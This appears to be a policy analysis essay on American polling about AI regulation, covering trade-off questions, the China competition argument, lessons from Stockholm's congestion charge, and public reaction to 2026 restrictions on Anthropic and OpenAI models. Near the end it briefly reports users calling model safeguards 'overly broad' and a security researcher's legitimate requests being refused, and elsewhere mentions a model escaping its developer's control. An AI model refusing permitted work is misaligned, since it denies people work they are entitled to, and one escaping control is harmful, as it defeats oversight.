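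About half of Americans see a personal benefit in AI that restrictions could take away. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 50% said AI was good for them, 49% said it was bad for them, and 57% said it was bad for society. At least 7% therefore thought it was good for them but bad for society. Under a restriction, those people would give up a private benefit for a public one. But only 3% of respondents called AI "extremely" good for them, so few would be giving up something they valued very highly.

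People may also feel they have less to lose from delaying AI, because they expect less from it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, reports that Americans had become less optimistic about what AI would do for the economy, productivity and jobs.

### What do people say they would give up?

The best-known trade-off question comes from an earlier Gallup survey, in 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies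 Project, which is concerned with keeping America ahead in technology and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the demand for rules.

The word "maintain" in Gallup's question may have increased support by appealing to status quo bias. It also doesn't fit licensing well, because the United States had no federal licence for frontier models. Gallup did not explore which rules people had in mind.

Axios and Harris asked about a different drawback in a poll the same year. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Both this question and Gallup's made speed look reckless, and neither offered the current pace under the current rules as an option.

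The bigger weakness is that many respondents would welcome slower AI development, which is supposed to be the drawback. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times. Telling these people that a rule would slow AI down gives them another reason to support it.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so most of the support came from people who already wanted a slowdown. For the other 23%, slower development was a drawback, or at least something they hadn't asked for. At least 9 points of the support (86 − 77) must have come from this group, so at least 39% of them (9 ÷ 23) backed the standards. The true share could be much higher.

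#### Questions that come closer to a personal cost

On 13–15 June, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens about regulating AI and taxing its use. Of these, 68% thought AI needed regulation and 13% didn't. On the tax, 40% were in favour, 28% were opposed and 32% weren't sure. At least 28% of respondents therefore wanted regulation but did not favour the tax.

Support for the tax, which might cost users money, was 28 points lower than support for licensing, but more people still favoured the tax than opposed it. The comparison is imperfect because a tax and a licence are different measures, and the question gave no tax rate. Some respondents may have pictured OpenAI paying the tax, while others may have pictured an extra charge on their own subscription.

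Two of the most detailed academic surveys don't specify what people would give up under the policies they cover. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how much AI would affect them and whether the effect would be good or bad. But the proposals in their experiment varied only in aim, author and level of government, and none included a price or a waiting time. The AIMS statements that Bullock and colleagues analysed mention regulation that "slows down AI development" and a ban on large data centres, but don't describe how either would affect respondents.

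Someone who agrees that regulation should slow AI down might or might not be willing to pay $10 more a month for their chatbot.

### Does the argument about China lower support?

AI companies were making the competition argument before most voters had thought about AI regulation. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes Sam Altman telling people in liberal democracies to "cheer on the success of OpenAI" rather than the success of authoritarian governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft warned that China would race ahead if American companies slowed down. President Trump has since made much the same argument.

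The argument that American limits on AI would backfire has three steps. First, the limits slow American companies but not Chinese ones. China then gains military and economic power from better AI. Finally, the danger from more powerful Chinese AI outweighs whatever safety the limits provided.

In the earlier cost-benefit test, a person favours a rule when *p* × *h* × *r* > *c*. The China argument lowers *r*, the share of the risk that the rule removes, and raises *c*, its cost. Suppose a woman values the whole danger from AI (*p* × *h*) at 100 units and the cost of a compute cap at 30. If she thinks the cap would remove 60% of the danger, she supports it, since 60 is more than 30. If she becomes convinced that China will carry on regardless and the cap will remove only 20%, she opposes it, even though she is just as afraid of AI as before.

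The argument is weaker against some rules than others. An American model that escapes its developer's control could harm Americans whichever country is ahead, so testing American models is useful even if China doesn't test its own. The government can also try to slow China down directly, for example through export controls. In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI to adversaries. A voter can consistently support both these controls and domestic licensing.

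#### Polls with and without China

The best test would be to mention China to a random half of respondents. None of the main trade-off polls did this, but some mentioned foreign rivals and others didn't.

Balara reports that about 80% of voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred a careful approach to AI, while about 20% preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a more demanding question in April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead to China. Even on those terms, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

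The table's last column leaves out people who were unsure or gave no answer, because only some polls allowed those responses.

| Poll | Foreign rivals mentioned? | Cautious option | Faster option, or opposed | Cautious share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Vigers and Lall, 2025 | No | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | No | 86% | 9% | 91% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | No | 77% | 23% | 77% |
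| Fox News, reported by Balara, December 2025 | Yes | About 80% | About 20% | About 80% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Yes | 73% | 23% | 76% |

When pollsters mentioned foreign rivals, 76% to 80% of respondents preferred caution, compared with 77% to 91% when they didn't. Mentioning rivals might therefore reduce support by around 15 points or have no effect, but a large majority preferred caution either way. The questions differ in too many other ways for a better estimate. The argument about foreign rivals does seem to persuade some people, including many of Trump's voters in the September Politico poll.

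Some voters who told Change Research they would risk the US lead in AI may have believed that China was already ahead, and so may not have thought they had much to lose. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of 3,488 adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

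Most people want the United States to be ahead of China in AI, but not very strongly. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, at least 59% held both views. But Pew Research Center found that only 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important. When AP-NORC asked people to rate government priorities on a similar scale, about 80% gave one of the top two ratings to keeping AI under human control, and slightly under half did so for competing with China.

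#### Older and younger voters

In the Pew survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older voters were also the strongest supporters of government testing and review in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, so wanting the country to lead in AI evidently doesn't stop people from supporting oversight.

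Younger Americans are more likely to want AI slowed down. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over wanted slower development in the AP-NORC poll. Balara found the same pattern in December. If older voters want checks without delay, and younger voters want delay but are less sure about government checks, the China argument should reduce older people's support for a compute cap more than their support for a licence. No major poll appears to have compared the two rules directly.

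### Does support grow once a rule takes effect?

Stockholm's congestion charge is a well-known example of a costly rule that became popular. From January to the end of July 2006, the city ran a trial that charged drivers for entering or leaving its centre at busy times. About a third of residents had supported the idea beforehand. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial, and in September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. It became permanent in 2007, and by 2011 about 70% of residents supported it.

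Edinburgh held its referendum in 2005, before anyone had tried the congestion charge. About three-quarters of voters said no, and the city dropped the plan. Edinburgh and Stockholm differ in many ways, but voting before trying the charge probably affected the result. However, several municipalities around Stockholm, where many commuters lived, held their own votes, and most rejected the charge.

Smoking bans followed a similar course. Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in March 2004. The International Tobacco Control project interviewed smokers shortly before the ban and again late that year or early the next. Their support for a complete ban in pubs rose from 13% to 46%, although they now had to go outside to smoke. That was still less than half, but the great majority of pubs complied with the ban.

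Several mechanisms could explain such changes:

- **Visible benefits.** Drivers noticed shorter queues, and people came home from the pub without smelling of smoke.
- **Smaller costs than people feared.** Some drivers switched to the bus or travelled at another time and found it bearable.
- **Status quo bias.** Once a charge exists, abolishing it becomes the risky change.
- **Resignation.** People stop resenting a rule they can't alter, and may adjust their opinions to match.

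The first two mechanisms depend on how well the rule works, while the other two could raise support even for a useless rule. Stockholm's experience can't fully separate these mechanisms, but resignation alone is a poor explanation, because most of the city's voters backed the charge when they still had the power to end it.

#### Why a compute cap is different

Stockholm's residents could see the effect of the congestion charge because traffic fell when the trial began and much of it came back when the trial ended. A government can't safely run the same kind of test on a compute cap, because lifting the cap for a few months could allow the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

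A year without a disaster doesn't help either. Suppose a voter is deciding between two theories: that the cap prevented a disaster, or that there was never any danger. Each theory predicts a quiet year with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them afterwards are

odds after = odds before × (1 / 1) = odds before

so she should be exactly as undecided as she was before. The quiet year is evidence against a third theory, that AI was dangerous and the cap was useless, but it can't tell her whether she needed the cap.

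Some of a cap's costs are just as hard to see, such as the drugs that researchers never discover because of it. Most people might therefore have no strong feelings about a cap, and status quo bias might be enough to keep it in place. This could change if a foreign company released a better model that Americans envied. As chips became cheaper, a fixed cap would also block more developers from work they could otherwise afford. Stockholm's drivers faced no such growing burden, and they got shorter queues in return.

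Licensing is more likely to show results, because a regulator can publish what its testers found in a model it refused to license. A release restriction on an existing model is probably the hardest to make popular, because the model's users know what they have lost, while the attack the restriction was meant to prevent remains hypothetical.

### How did people react to the restrictions of 2026?

#### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

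The Commerce Department imposed the year's best-known restriction, export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, on 12 June. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier, according to the broadcaster DW. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after company officials travelled to Washington to argue their case. Ordinary users lost Fable for nearly three weeks but could still use Anthropic's other models.

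Mythos became available again only to a vetted group of American organisations. Much of that restriction was in place before the order, because Anthropic had already judged the model's hacking abilities too powerful for broad release.

Business customers complained about the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration two days later. They objected partly on safety grounds, saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" who needed them to find and fix security flaws. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could also push people into less transparent workarounds.

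Not every executive quoted by Bloomberg Government rejected restrictions in principle. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, doubted that Mythos needed restricting yet but thought a later model might. The executives had far more at stake than the average subscriber, so their reaction is weak evidence of how the public would react.

Two national polls took place during the suspension, but neither asked whether people approved of it. The Economist/YouGov began interviewing the day after the order, and Verasight interviewed people the following week. Most of Verasight's respondents supported letting the government block risky systems, but most also knew too little about the dispute to take a side. Republicans sided with the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, and Verasight reports that Democrats also trusted the government more, even though the administration was Republican.

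Support for blocking risky models remained high while the government was blocking one, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of release restrictions. But few respondents could have relied on that model, because it had been public for only three days.

#### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI itself imposed the limits on GPT-6 Astra. The public version, which it began releasing in September, refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber features for a small group of testers. No major poll appears to have asked what people thought of the limits.

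In its June statement, Anthropic said many users had complained that Fable's safeguards were "overly broad", which suggests that at least some users dislike such limits. The company mentioned the complaints to show how strong its safeguards were, and didn't say how many it had received. Polls about "slower development" don't measure the burden on users such as a security researcher whose legitimate request is refused.

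Pointer reports that in September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The AP-NORC poll can't show how people reacted, because interviewing ended on 28 September, the day the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. The cancellation took nothing away from anyone outside the company, unlike the withdrawal of GPT-4o, which its users protested.

Customers can also escape a company's limits more easily than limits set by law. A programmer who dislikes Astra's refusals can try a rival's model, and a subscriber who was waiting for GPT-6.1 can cancel and switch to another company. If Congress applied the same limits to every developer, both customers would have to accept them or look for a foreign model, and they might become much angrier.
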